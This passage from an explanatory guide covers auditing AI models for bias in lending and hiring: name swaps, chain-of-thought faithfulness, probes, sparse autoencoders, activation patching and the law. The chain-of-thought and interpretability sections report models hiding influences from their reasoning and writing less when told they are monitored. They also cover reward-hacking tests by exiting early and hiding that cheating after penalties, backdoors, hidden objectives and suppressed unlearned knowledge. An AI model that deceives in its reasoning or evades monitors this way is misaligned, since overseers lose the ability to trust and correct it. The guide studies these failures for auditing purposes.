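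Running the same files repeatedly is no substitute for testing more files, because it gives no information about other applicants. Testing more groups also raises the chance of a false alarm. If the auditor had made four such comparisons, a common correction would require a result that chance produces at most 1.25% of the time, and the 3% here would not meet that threshold.

### Audits that disagree on the direction of bias

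In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) ran this kind of test on 14 models. They used 6,006 real job advertisements and up to four pairs of invented candidates for each, identical except for distinctively Black or white names, and asked each model whether to advance each candidate to a phone interview. The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, approved only the white candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black candidate in 443. Out of 24,024 pairs, that is a gap of 2.12 percentage points in favour of white names, about the size found among human employers.

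Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names by 0.4 to 3.0 points and four showed no clear gap. Two of those nine results would not be statistically significant after correcting for testing 14 models. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the twelve later models tested for sex bias favoured women, by up to 5.8 points.

Gao and colleagues think that changes in the training that follows text prediction probably caused the reversal. Their results are consistent with this explanation but do not test it, and the comparison includes only one earlier model. The later models also differ considerably from one another. Llama-3.1-8B had the largest gap in favour of Black names, while the bigger Llama-3.3-70B, released four months later, had none distinguishable from chance.

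Keita and colleagues found that language models estimated higher salaries for men than for women. They made twelve versions of each of 2,484 anonymous résumés, one for a man and one for a woman from each of six racial or ethnic groups. Five models then estimated a salary for each version, first as an ordinary recruiter and then as a senior one. The average estimate was 1% to 2.8% higher for men in all ten combinations of model and role. Differences by race were less consistent.

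But the male and female versions differed in more than name, title and pronouns. A woman might be described as an "understanding" professional and a "people manager", and a man as a "technical" professional and a "technical lead". When the researchers gave both versions the same descriptions, the male name, title and pronouns raised the estimate in three of four models acting as ordinary recruiters and in one of four acting as senior recruiters. Where the researchers detected this effect, it accounted for a third to three fifths of the gap. The rest came from the descriptions, which a recruiter might defend as information about the job.

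The two studies measured different outputs, which may be why their results disagree. A model could be more likely to choose a woman for an interview and still estimate a lower salary for her, perhaps because its training text records that women earn less. According to Vohra and Ravikiran, an earlier study by Nghiem and colleagues in 2024 found that models favoured some groups when choosing whom to hire but penalised the same groups when setting salaries.

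The earlier studies that Keita and colleagues review also have mixed results. One found that models favoured white over Hispanic applicants. Another had a GPT model score about 361,000 résumés and found higher scores for women but lower scores for Black men. A third, by Karvonen and Marks, added realistic details about the employer to the prompt and found gaps of up to 12 points in interview rates in favour of Black and female candidates. Simple instructions to avoid bias did not remove these gaps.

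Comparing two groups only with each other can also miss an effect on both. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) included résumés with no name and found two effects that a comparison of men with women would have missed. One Gemini model scored an underqualified résumé lower with a name of either gender than with no name, and one Claude model scored a well-qualified résumé higher with a name of either gender.

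### When the audit affects the result

Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether the form of the question explains such disagreements. An earlier study of charitable aid had found that models favoured minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking them side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran tried ratings, rankings and yes-or-no decisions in hiring, lending and emergency medical triage, using 12 invented files for each and five models from 2026.

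The reversal did not appear. After correction for 36 planned comparisons, no racial or ethnic group differed significantly from white applicants in any field or form. In hiring, Black names raised the average rating by 0.047 on a scale from 1 to 5, about half the effect in the charity study, and had no detectable effect on who was shortlisted. The analysis recovered 0.48 of a large planted bias of 0.50, but it was much less reliable for biases of the size in dispute. The lending and triage rankings could not rule out a penalty as large as the one in the charity study.

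The result conflicts less with Gao and colleagues' result than it seems to. Both studies included the Chinese model Qwen3.5-397B, which favoured Black names by about 1 point in the larger study. Vohra and Ravikiran pooled its results with those of four other models, and an average across five can hide a small gap in one model.

The order of the applicants mattered at least as much as their names. The first of four applicants in a list gained 0.11 places on average. A lender that listed its applicants alphabetically would consistently give this advantage to surnames early in the alphabet.

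Rewording the prompt seemed to lower the ratings of Black applicants by 0.32 relative to white applicants, but that part of the test had paired the two groups with different files. When the researchers compared the same files, the effect shrank to 0.01. Putting every file under every name avoids mistaking differences between files for differences in how the model treats each group.

A model may respond differently when a test is obvious. When the researchers asked models to rank four identical files with different names, the models tied them every time. Asked afterwards what the request was for, the models described it as a fairness or bias test in 89% of cases. But they also tied every set of files that differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, so the ties do not show that the models behaved differently because they recognised a test. Since the instructions allowed ties, an auditor can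 learn very little from equal ranks for equal files. When the researchers mixed the names among files of differing quality, the purpose was less obvious, and only 2% of the answers mentioned a fairness test.

### What swapping names leaves out

A name swap is the flip test applied to text, so it misses discrimination that has already shaped the file. Both copies of the refused applicant's file would show an income of $40,000, even if prejudice in hiring had lowered it. To test for counterfactual fairness, the auditor would also have to change the income and anything in the letter and the reference that depends on it.

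Names are also an imperfect signal of race. They convey education, income and citizenship, so a model may be responding to class rather than race. "Mrs" conveys marital status, which affected the salary estimates of one of the five models in Keita and colleagues' study. Keita and colleagues also checked whether four models could identify the intended group from a full profile. The models did so at least 98.5% of the time for Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions, but only 8% for white ones, mostly because they answered that they could not tell. Comparing "Black" with "white" versions may therefore mean comparing a clear signal of race with almost no signal.

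The name swap has one great advantage: an auditor can change the name and see what the lender's model outputs without assuming a causal model. A gap is good evidence that something the name conveys affects the decision, and that alone may be a serious finding. However, people are likely to read too much into the absence of a gap.

PopResume, a 2026 study that Keita and colleagues mention, goes further by separating differences that arise through qualifications from those that arise through proxies. This is closer to the path-dependent version of counterfactual fairness, and it again requires a judgment about which paths are unfair.

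### Planting a hint

Many current models write a chain of thought before they answer, and an auditor might expect it to mention race or a postcode if either influenced the decision. Researchers test this expectation by planting an influence whose effect they can measure, then checking whether the chain of thought mentions it.

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues reported an early test of whether a model's written reasoning reveals what influenced its answer. They gave models worked examples of multiple-choice questions in which the right answer was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new questions, and accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a set of 13 tasks. The written reasoning gave other grounds for the wrong answers and almost never mentioned the pattern.

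Those models had no special training in reasoning. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) examined the same question in models that did. According to 科学なるほど新聞's Japanese-language explainer *AIの「考え中」の文* (2026), when Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed its answer to match a hint, its chain of thought mentioned using the hint only 25% of the time on average, compared with 39% for the Chinese model DeepSeek R1. Claude's chains that left out the hint were about 1.4 times as long as those that mentioned it, and often worked through the options one by one, so brevity was not the reason for the omissions.

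*Lie to Me* (2026) enlarged the experiment to 12 models and six kinds of hint. For each combination, the procedure is:

1. Ask the question without a hint and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a particular option.
3. Count the hint as influential only if the answer changed, and changed to that option.
4. In those cases, check whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

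The 498 questions produced 35,856 runs with a hint, and the answer changed to the hinted option in 10,276 of them (29%). Some of those changes must be accidents, because a model can give a different answer when asked the same question twice. If it did so 9% of the time and chose evenly among three other options, it would land on the hinted one in about 3% of runs without any influence from the hint, and not mentioning the hint would then be truthful. Accidents at that rate would explain only a small part of the 29%, but they would make up a larger share of the changes for hints that seldom work.

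*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) raises a more basic objection, that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, a hint might lead a model to consider one option first and find a real argument for it, and that argument might then determine the answer. The chain of thought would be incomplete, but what it reported would be true. This is a fair point about the word "faithful", but it does not help the lender much. If the applicant's name led the model to look harder for faults in her file, a list of real faults would still omit the influence of her name, which is what she most needs to know.

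*Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) combines the hint experiment with the paired audit and applies it to hiring, loans and university admissions. Its loan task uses 2,500 artificial applications. The method changes one concept at a time and uses McNemar's test to find which concepts affect the decision. It then discards any concept that the chains of thought mention too often. The remaining concepts influence decisions but go largely unmentioned, so someone reading only the model's stated reasons would miss them.

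A rationale can also repeat a bias already in the file. Keita and colleagues found that models described female candidates with more words for warmth and fewer for agency. Most of the difference reflected the adjectives the researchers had put into the résumés, and the names, titles and pronouns alone seldom had a significant effect.

### Hard problems without written steps

A chain of thought is most informative when the model needs it to reach the answer, but models need it less and less. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, tests how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing out any steps. 凤凰网 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes. The best model tested earlier could solve only problems that would take such a student about six minutes.

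*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* used a wider range of tasks and estimated that the time horizon was probably 15 to 40 minutes. Before Astra, the same group had predicted that models might pass seven minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

These are mathematical and reasoning problems rather than loan applications. But a loan officer can decide an ordinary application in much less than 40 minutes, so it would be unwise to assume that a current model needs written steps to do the same. The model could decide to refuse an application before writing any reasoning, and then write reasoning that justifies the refusal.

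OpenAI attributes part of the change to ordinary progress in language models. A model's perplexity measures how uncertain it is about the next token; a perplexity of 10 is equivalent to choosing among ten equally likely options. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that lower perplexity after the first stage of training was associated with a greater ability to reason without writing, and that some changes in network design increased that ability further. OpenAI relied on indirect measures, which it calls imperfect, but it expects chains of thought to become less useful for monitoring as models improve. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026), the pseudonymous draganover collects further evidence for the same link and asks all leading developers to publish their figures. Because every developer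 wants lower perplexity, visible reasoning can be lost without anyone intending it. OpenAI told Axios, in *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026), that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models and that this was not deliberate. The company's safety document for Astra, quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*, reports "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability".

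AISI also asked models to leave a given subject out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones but were still less able to sustain it over tens of thousands of words. The institute tested only explicit instructions and gives no figure for ordinary use, but lenders do give models instructions. A prompt that forbids any mention of race or neighbourhood could remove those subjects from the reasoning without changing the decisions. Keita and colleagues cite one study in which fairness instructions only hid a bias at the surface.

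A model may also write a different chain of thought when it is being observed. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI found that its AI agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told they were being monitored. In one test before its release, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs. An auditor should therefore prefer chains of thought that the lender saved from real decisions over ones produced for the audit.

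Those records may not exist, or may contain only a summary of the model's reasoning. *Beyond Training* (2026), which reviewed suppliers' documentation in May 2026, found that OpenAI's interface gives customers a summary of the reasoning and withholds the original. Anthropic's can return the full text, a summary or nothing, and returns nothing by default for some models. If the lender rents its model from one of these companies, the "reasoning" in its files could be a generated summary of other generated text.

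### Why auditors should still read it

Written reasoning is still useful for auditing. In a 2025 OpenAI experiment described in 科学なるほど新聞, models sometimes cheated on a task by leaving a test early and making it look as if they had passed. A monitor that checked only their actions caught about 60% of the cheating, while one that also read their reasoning caught 95%. *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, a later and broader set of OpenAI tests, also found that monitors did substantially better when they could read the reasoning, and that longer reasoning was easier to monitor.

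The same explainer reports that when developers penalised a model for reasoning about cheating, it cheated less but did not stop, and its written reasoning no longer mentioned the cheating. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a joint paper by researchers from several companies and institutes, calls such reasoning imperfect and possibly fragile evidence, and asks developers to consider how their decisions affect it.

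Training can also make reasoning easier to monitor. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards chains of thought for carrying information about the model's own output. This stage restored some monitorability in three models that earlier training had made harder to monitor. It uses no monitor, so the model has no particular monitor to learn to evade. However, a chain of thought that predicts the output well could still omit a cause of it.

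*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind AISI's findings, concludes that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI expected. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially for behaviour that is hard to hide or that requires long reasoning. Bias in a loan decision is not hard to hide and does not require long reasoning, so a lender's auditor has less reason to trust monitoring than someone looking for an elaborate fraud.

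An auditor can learn much more from a chain of thought that mentions a factor than from one that doesn't. Suppose an applicant's race influences 10% of the lender's decisions, and the chain of thought mentions race in 25% of those cases, the rate at which Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned hints it had used, and in 1% of the others. Among 1,000 decisions, race is mentioned in 25 of the 100 it influenced and in 9 of the remaining 900. A mention therefore raises the probability that race influenced a decision from 10% to 74%, while the absence of a mention lowers it only to about 8%.

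The auditor should search the saved reasoning for any mention of race, sex or a likely proxy, and test whether each one affected the decision. If the reasoning for refusing an applicant mentions her neighbourhood, the auditor can change the address in a copy of her file, run each version a hundred times and compare the approval rates.

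## Inspecting a model's internal activity

Suppose the lender runs an open-weight language model on its own computers, so the auditor has white-box access. The model refused the applicant, and its written reasoning mentions her missed payments but not her race. The auditor can look for a representation of race in the activations. Anthropic's *decomposing language models into understandable components* explains that researchers with this access can record every neuron at once, silence or stimulate any of them, and test the network's response to any input.

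A language model computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token at every layer. Each layer takes the list as input and adds to it, and the final version determines the probabilities for the next token. If the applicant's file has 5,000 tokens and the model has 60 layers with 5,000 activations per list, the file alone produces 1.5 billion activations. Researchers have several ways to reduce them to something a person can use.

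### Probes

A probe is a small model that predicts a property of the input from another model's activations. To build one for race, the auditor would:

1. Run files from applicants whose race is on record through the lender's model, and save the activations at one layer for one token, such as the last one before the decision.
2. Use most of these files to fit a formula with one weight per activation: probe score = b + w₁ × h₁ + w₂ × h₂ + … Training adjusts only the probe and leaves the lender's model alone.
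3. Predict race in the remaining files and count how often the probe is right.

If half of the applicants are Black and the probe is right about race 90% of the time, the activations carry information about race. This is expected, because the names, addresses and phrasing in the file carry it too, and a model that turns text into numbers will keep some of it. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, compare probes to thermometers inserted into a network's layers and point out that detecting information does not explain how the model uses it to produce an output.

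The probe may not even have found a representation of race. In a segregated city where postcode alone predicts race correctly 85% of the time, a probe could reach 85% accuracy by reading activations that represent only postcode. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) warn in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that probes detect correlations rather than causal variables.

A failed probe also proves little, because the information may be in another layer or in a form that a weighted sum cannot detect. Suppose two activations are always equal for one group (both 1 or both −1) and always opposite for the other. Comparing the two activations would separate the groups perfectly, but no choice of weights in the formula above would do so.

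### Sparse autoencoders

The auditor can build a probe only for a property that somebody has thought of and labelled. Without needing labels, a sparse autoencoder learns a large set of candidate features, each with its own direction in the activations, and represents any list of activations as a sum of a few of these features. In 2023, Anthropic used this approach to split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features.

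Training makes the following sum as small as possible:

squared reconstruction error + λ × total strength of the active features

The coefficient λ sets how strongly training favours descriptions with a low total strength. In the earlier example of three features in two neurons, two descriptions matched the activations exactly. One had A and B at strength 1 each, and the other had A and B at 1.5 each and C at 0.5. With λ at 0.1, the penalties are 0.2 and 0.35, so training favours the first, whether or not the network works that way.

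Someone then has to name the features, usually by reading the passages that activate each one most strongly. The auditor might find a feature that responds to historically Black colleges, certain first names and certain neighbourhoods, and label it "African American". This is a useful lead, and nobody had to think of looking for it in advance. But the method has the same limitation as a probe, because the feature could be active in every Black applicant's file without affecting any decision.

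Failing to find such a feature wouldn't clear the lender either, because sparse autoencoders can have unpredictable gaps in what they cover. Barez and colleagues list other common failures, including features that never activate, duplicated features, and features that change when researchers retrain the autoencoder from a different random start.

### Removing or replacing activations

To find out whether the model uses what it represents, the auditor has to change the representation and watch the output. Suppose two models each compute two activations for every applicant. In both, h₁ is 1 for Black applicants and 0 for white applicants, and h₂ measures ability to repay. Model P's score is h₂, model Q's score is h₂ − 0.2 × h₁, and the lender approves anyone who scores at least 0.5. For a Black applicant whose h₂ is 0.6:

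| | Model P | Model Q |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy of a probe for race | 100% | 100% |
| Her score | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Her score with h₁ set to 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

A probe gives the same result for both models. The intervention has no effect on model P but reverses model Q's refusal, which shows that race changed that model's decision.

In a real model, researchers can set an activation to zero or to its average, add a chosen pattern to the activations (called steering), or copy in activations from a different input (called patching). The auditor could use patching on two versions of the applicant's file that differ only in the name, one typically white and the other typically Black. Suppose the model approves the white version in 45% of runs and the Black version in 35%. The auditor then reruns the Black version, replacing the part of the activations that represents race with the corresponding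 part from the white version. If approvals rise to 43%, that part accounts for about 8 of the 10 percentage points between the two versions. Copying in the other direction should lower the white version's approvals by a similar amount.

The name swap showed that the name mattered, and patching helps show why. The model might have reacted to race, for instance, or to an unusual spelling. Patching can also test cues that are hard to edit in the text, such as dialect spread through a long letter.

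An intervention that changes nothing is weaker evidence than one that changes the model's behavior. If either of two parts of a model is enough to cause a refusal, removing one leaves the refusal in place, so an auditor who tested them one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither matters. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this overdetermination and describes it as a particular problem for causal methods. Self-repair, in which other parts compensate for the removed one, has the same effect.

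A change in the output can be misleading too, since pushing activations far enough in almost any direction will disrupt a model. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues steered 16 models to try to switch off their backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular trigger sets off. Steering along a direction taken from a probe that Anthropic had proposed for detecting such models worked no better than steering in random directions. A direction built from the trigger itself did better, but someone who suspects a backdoor would not normally know the trigger. *Ghost Hunt* also found that multiple-choice tests can miss the damage that steering does to a model's written answers.

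### Knowledge that a test misses

Interventions can also reveal information that a model has but no longer outputs. Developers sometimes use "unlearning", extra training meant to remove dangerous knowledge such as hacking techniques. In their work on single neurons, Shone and Dunlap examined 23 models that had gone through this training. 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese-language account of their results, describes the tests.

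The questions came from a set of 1,987 multiple-choice questions on cybersecurity. When the models had to pick A, B, C or D, some scored close to the 25% expected from guessing, so the unlearning seemed to have worked. The researchers then removed the letters and compared the probabilities each model gave to the text of each answer. Fourteen of the 23 models still gave the correct answer the highest probability on most of the questions they had got right before unlearning.

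For two of the unlearning methods, the extra training had shifted the activations in a consistent direction whenever a question was about cybersecurity. The correct answer ranked first 32% to 47% of the time before the researchers removed that shift, and 72% to 84% of the time afterwards. In a few other models, resetting several dozen of about 460,000 neurons brought some of the suppressed answers back to first place.

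A lender could make the same mistake with race. If it trained its model never to mention an applicant's race, and then tested only for such mentions, the model could pass and still use race in its decisions.

### Editing race out of hiring decisions

Karvonen and Marks (2025) found that language models favoured Black and female candidates by up to 12 percentage points when hiring prompts included realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The models' written reasoning did not reveal this bias. Karvonen and Marks also used an intervention to reduce it.

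In the open-weight models, whose activations they could alter, the researchers used a simple artificial dataset to find the directions associated with race and gender. They then edited the activations each time a model assessed a candidate. The method, affine concept editing, moves every candidate to the same position along the chosen direction and leaves the rest of the activations unchanged. For example, if Black candidates averaged 3 along the race direction and white candidates averaged 1, the edit could set everyone to 2.

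The gaps fell below 2.5 points in every case and below 1 point in most, while the models' general performance stayed largely the same. The directions came from artificial examples but still worked in the realistic hiring prompts, which is better evidence than success on the data used to find them. The result also supports the claim that the models' representations of race affected their decisions, because the edit should not have narrowed the gaps if the models represented race without using it.

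However, the edit only makes a model behave more like one that has no access to a candidate's race. The model still uses a salary or job history that prejudice has already damaged. A lender using this method could therefore get equal results when it swaps names, yet fail a test for counterfactual fairness.

### Putting activations into words

Probes and sparse autoencoders produce numbers that a specialist has to interpret. In May 2026, Anthropic introduced a tool that produces sentences. A natural language autoencoder consists of two modified copies of the model under study:

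1. The verbaliser receives a list of activations and writes a description of it.
2. The reconstructor receives only the description and tries to recover the activations.
3. Training rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions, and also improves the reconstructor.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

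1 − average squared reconstruction error ÷ average squared distance of the activations from their mean

Guessing the average activations every time scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. Initial training on ordinary summaries of text brings the two copies to about 0.3 or 0.4, and the finished autoencoders reach 0.6 to 0.8. At a score of 0.7, the error is still 30% of the error from guessing the average.

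This measure doesn't require the descriptions to be true, or even readable. The verbaliser is rewarded if the reconstructor can use the text. Training on summaries and a penalty for straying from normal language keep the text readable, and tests suggest that it becomes more informative as training goes on. But it can contain invented details. If a passage is about a dynasty, for example, the description might name a king whom the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme is usually right even when the details are wrong, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it appears in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens.

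The researchers tested some descriptions by changing the model's activations. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers edited the description, replacing the rabbit and related words with a mouse and words to match, and ran both versions through the reconstructor. They then added the difference between the two results to the model's activations. When this change was strong enough, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The method worked only about half the time, and some of the resulting lines made little sense.

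A case from testing an early version of Opus 4.6 is closer to an auditor's work. The model sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. In one conversation, the tool's descriptions referred to a user whose first language was really Russian, even before the word "vodka" appeared. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". The descriptions led them to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the questions into English but left the answers in the original language. The researchers could inspect that data directly, so their conclusion did not depend on trusting the tool.

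These autoencoders also pick up traits such as a user's gender or occupation when the context implies them. If the auditor applied one to the lender's model, it might well produce the words "a Black woman with two missed payments". This would give the auditor roughly the same information as a probe, with the added risk that the tool had made it up. Without an intervention, the description would not be evidence that her race affected the decision, though it might seem to be.

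Some claims about activations, such as whether a model recognised that it was being tested, have no correct answer to check against. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that descriptions of a model's activations referred to a test on 26% of problems in a popular coding benchmark, but in under 1% of ordinary conversations. In a test of whether the model would take destructive actions while writing code, the rate was 16%, although the model never wrote that it was in a test. The researchers could not check these rates directly, so they checked whether the measure behaved as it should, and found that rewriting test scenarios to be more realistic lowered it.

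### Searching for a hidden objective

An auditor may suspect that something is wrong without knowing what to look for. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues staged an audit under these conditions. They taught a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 about errors in reward models, the models that grade outputs during training, and then trained it to exploit some of those errors. It also exploited errors that this training had never rewarded it for exploiting, which suggested a general objective of getting high grades. The visible signs were dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to every recipe.

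Four teams investigated the model without knowing how the researchers had trained it. Three found its hidden objective, using sparse autoencoders, unusual prompts and searches of the training data. The fourth team, which had only black-box access and no training data, did not find it.

This test was fair in that the auditors did not know the answer, but it can't show how much the internal tools contributed. The three successful teams had both the parameters and the training data. Even if access made no difference, there would be a one-in-four chance that the only team to fail was the black-box team. According to Anthropic, the interpretability tools in these earlier experiments worked by helping auditors trace the odd behaviour back to the training data. An outside auditor might never see that data, and in some cases no particular data would be responsible for the behaviour.

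Anthropic later set AI agents the same task without the training data. Agents with a natural language autoencoder found the hidden motivation 12% to 15% of the time. Without one, they found it less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. If there is a 10% chance that a model has such a motivation, and an audit would detect it 15% of the time, an audit that finds nothing lowers the chance only to about 8.6%.

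Shone and Dunlap's neuron study covered a wider range of hidden behaviours. 新智元 reports that it used 68 adapters, small sets of added parameters that change how a model behaves. Of these, 58 had a hidden behaviour, such as repeating a planted falsehood or assuming a user's gender, and ten were clean. The auditor was Claude Opus 5.5, which received only a folder for each model and no account of its training. It examined each of the 58 altered models three times with each of three sets of tools:

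| Tools | Audits that identified the behaviour |
| --- | --- |
| Outputs only | 40% |
| Outputs, plus steering along the directions that the extra training changed most | 61% |
| Outputs, steering and neuron readings | 75% |

In one case, the hidden behaviour was to talk about Israeli food only if the year was 2027. None of the audit's prompts mentioned 2027, so the behaviour never appeared in the outputs. The auditor with neuron readings still identified it all three times. The researchers think this works because extra training seems to reuse neurons whose functions were set during the original training, so a neuron's usual function gives a clue to the new behaviour.

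Each set of tools had 174 audits but only 58 different models, so the increase from 61% to 75% is less certain than it would be if every audit had used a different model. The percentages also exclude the clean models, so they don't measure how often the auditor would wrongly accuse one. Claude Opus 5.5 both produced the answers and graded them. It graded them against the training descriptions, but it might repeat a misreading it made when producing them, so a person should check a sample.

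The method compares each neuron with its counterpart in the model before the extra training, so an auditor needs both versions. Getting both would be easy if the lender had started from a public model and trained it further on its own past loans. The auditor could then look for neurons that normally respond to, say, churches or neighbourhoods and that the lender's training had changed. This would show what the lender added, but not any bias already in the public model.

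### False findings in untrained networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shows how easily such searches can go wrong. It replaces all the parameters of BERT, an older language model, with random numbers, erasing what it learned in training. It then runs 300 sentences from film reviews through the network and looks for activity associated with positive and negative reviews. Several patterns in several layers still pass the usual test for statistical significance, and a probe predicts the reviews' sentiment better than chance.

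The significant patterns mostly result from testing many possibilities. If an auditor checks 200 patterns at the 5% level, about ten will pass by chance. A stricter threshold, like the one for multiple comparisons in the name-swap audit, removes most of these chance results.

The probe still succeeds after that correction. A random network scrambles its input but doesn't erase it, so sentences that contain "awful" still produce different activations from sentences that contain "superb". The probe learns the connection between these words and sentiment from its own training examples. Similarly, a probe could find race in an untrained copy of the lender's model, because the files contain names and addresses.

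Other methods have similar problems. Researchers have found apparently interpretable features when they trained sparse autoencoders on random networks. Causal methods have also produced explanations of random networks, and exhaustive studies of very small networks have found many incompatible explanations that fit the same behaviour. More data doesn't help researchers choose between explanations that agree on everything they measure. *The Dead Salmons* recommends testing the network in more varied ways, usually through more targeted interventions, and reporting all the explanations that remain instead of picking one.

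### Controls an auditor should demand

If a consultant tells the auditor that the lender's model has a "race direction" that lowers Black applicants' chances of a loan, the auditor should ask for four things before accepting the claim.

1. **A comparison with random networks.** The consultant should repeat the whole analysis on copies of the model with random parameters. If the probe is right 90% of the time on the real model and between 78% and 84% on 20 random copies, most of its success comes from the text of the files. The real model does beat all 20 copies, which would happen by chance about one time in 21, or 4.8%. With fewer than 19 copies, even a perfect result could not reach the usual 5% level.
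2. **A test against a rival explanation.** The direction might represent postcode, social class or unusual names. The consultant should check where it places white applicants from mostly Black neighbourhoods and Black applicants from mostly white ones. If it follows the neighbourhood, the label is wrong, although the model may still be using a proxy.
3. **Predictions about new cases.** The consultant should write down, before running anything, which of several hundred new files the model will decide differently once the direction is removed. Someone who has read only the files should make the same predictions, so that the auditor can see whether the internal evidence adds anything.
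4. **An intervention with its own controls.** Removing the direction should change the decisions, and pushes of the same size in random directions should change far fewer. If removing it reverses 40 of 100 refusals and random pushes reverse 35, the model is probably just fragile. The consultant should also check that the edited model still handles ordinary applications properly.

A finding can pass the first two of these even if the model represents the feature but does not use it. It can also pass the intervention and be mislabelled, because a direction labelled as race may actually encode postcode, and removing it may change decisions too. The finding therefore needs to pass all of them before the auditor reports that race affected the decisions.

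The controls need not take much computing. None requires retraining the lender's model, and *The Dead Salmons* notes that some comparisons take a single run of the model or less. The paper exempts exploratory work from these standards because its purpose is to produce ideas for testing. A consultant can therefore look for leads without the controls, but needs them before accusing a lender of discrimination in a report.

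### Use by developers

Anthropic used natural language autoencoders in its pre-release audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. Its researchers look for recurring themes in the descriptions rather than single claims, and try to confirm what they find by independent methods before fully trusting it.

The amount of computation the tool needs has limited its wider use. It writes hundreds of tokens for every list of activations it reads, so Anthropic considered it impractical to run the tool over every token of a long text or to use it to monitor training on a large scale. At 300 tokens per list, describing one layer of a 5,000-token loan file would take 1.5 million tokens.

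By December 2026, according to Lindsey, Anthropic was nevertheless running monitors in production that were based on methods for translating activations into text. The team says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

A lender that rents its model from such a company cannot run these tools itself, because it never receives the activations. Anthropic has released its training code and trained autoencoders for several open models, so an auditor can use them when a lender runs one of those models. If the lender has trained its copy further, the auditor should first check that the autoencoder still reconstructs the copy's activations as well as the original's.

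## What the law requires auditors and deployers to show

Legal rules require particular kinds of evidence, so a lender could run every test described so far and still break the law by sending a refused applicant a vague letter. Depending on the rule, the lender may have to show a result (such as approval rates by race), give a reason, keep a record, or provide a human reviewer who can change the decision. In several of these laws, the "deployer" is the company that uses a model to make decisions, and the "developer" or "provider" is the company that built it.

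### Reasons for a refused loan

US lenders have had to explain refusals since the 1970s. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, the federal rule that implements it, a lender generally has 30 days from a completed application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses, it must give the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. It can't just say that she did not reach the qualifying score. The reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored, even if she can't see how they relate to repaying a loan.

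The official commentary on Regulation B accepts more than one way of choosing the reasons. The lender can compare the applicant, factor by factor, with the average of all applicants or with the average of those who only just passed. For the woman who earned $40,000, missed two payments and scored 0.3 under the three-parameter formula, the results could be:

| Comparison group | Group's averages | Her income | Her missed payments |
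| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All applicants | $60,000 and 0.5 missed payments | −0.10 | −0.30 |
| Applicants who only just passed | $38,000 and 0.9 missed payments | +0.01 | −0.22 |

A letter based on the first row would name her missed payments and her income, while one based on the second would name only her missed payments. Both letters would be true, so a reason missing from her letter may still have affected the decision.

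The lender has a harder job with the 200-variable network, because attribution methods can disagree about which factors mattered. Regulation B makes no exception for models that are hard to explain. If the lender used a language model, it couldn't safely copy the model's stated reasons into the letter, because they may omit whatever influenced the decision. A safer course is to pick candidate reasons with an attribution method, change the entry behind each one in a copy of her application, and record what happens to the score.

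### Meaningful information under EU law

If the applicant lived in Vienna, she could rely on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a purely automated decision that significantly affects them, unless a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it or they explicitly consent. If the decision is based on a contract or consent, they can still demand human intervention and contest it. Article 15 entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

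Lenders often buy scores from credit agencies, and the agencies used to argue that only the lender made a decision. In *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union announced its ruling that a score from the German agency SCHUFA is itself an automated decision, which the GDPR prohibits in principle, if the agency's clients give it a determining role. The Court relied on a German court's finding that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases" (Verfassungsblog, 2023).

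An auditor can measure how often loan officers depart from a model's score. If they approved only three of the last 1,000 applicants who scored below 0.5, the score probably had a determining role in the refusals, even though an employee signed each one.

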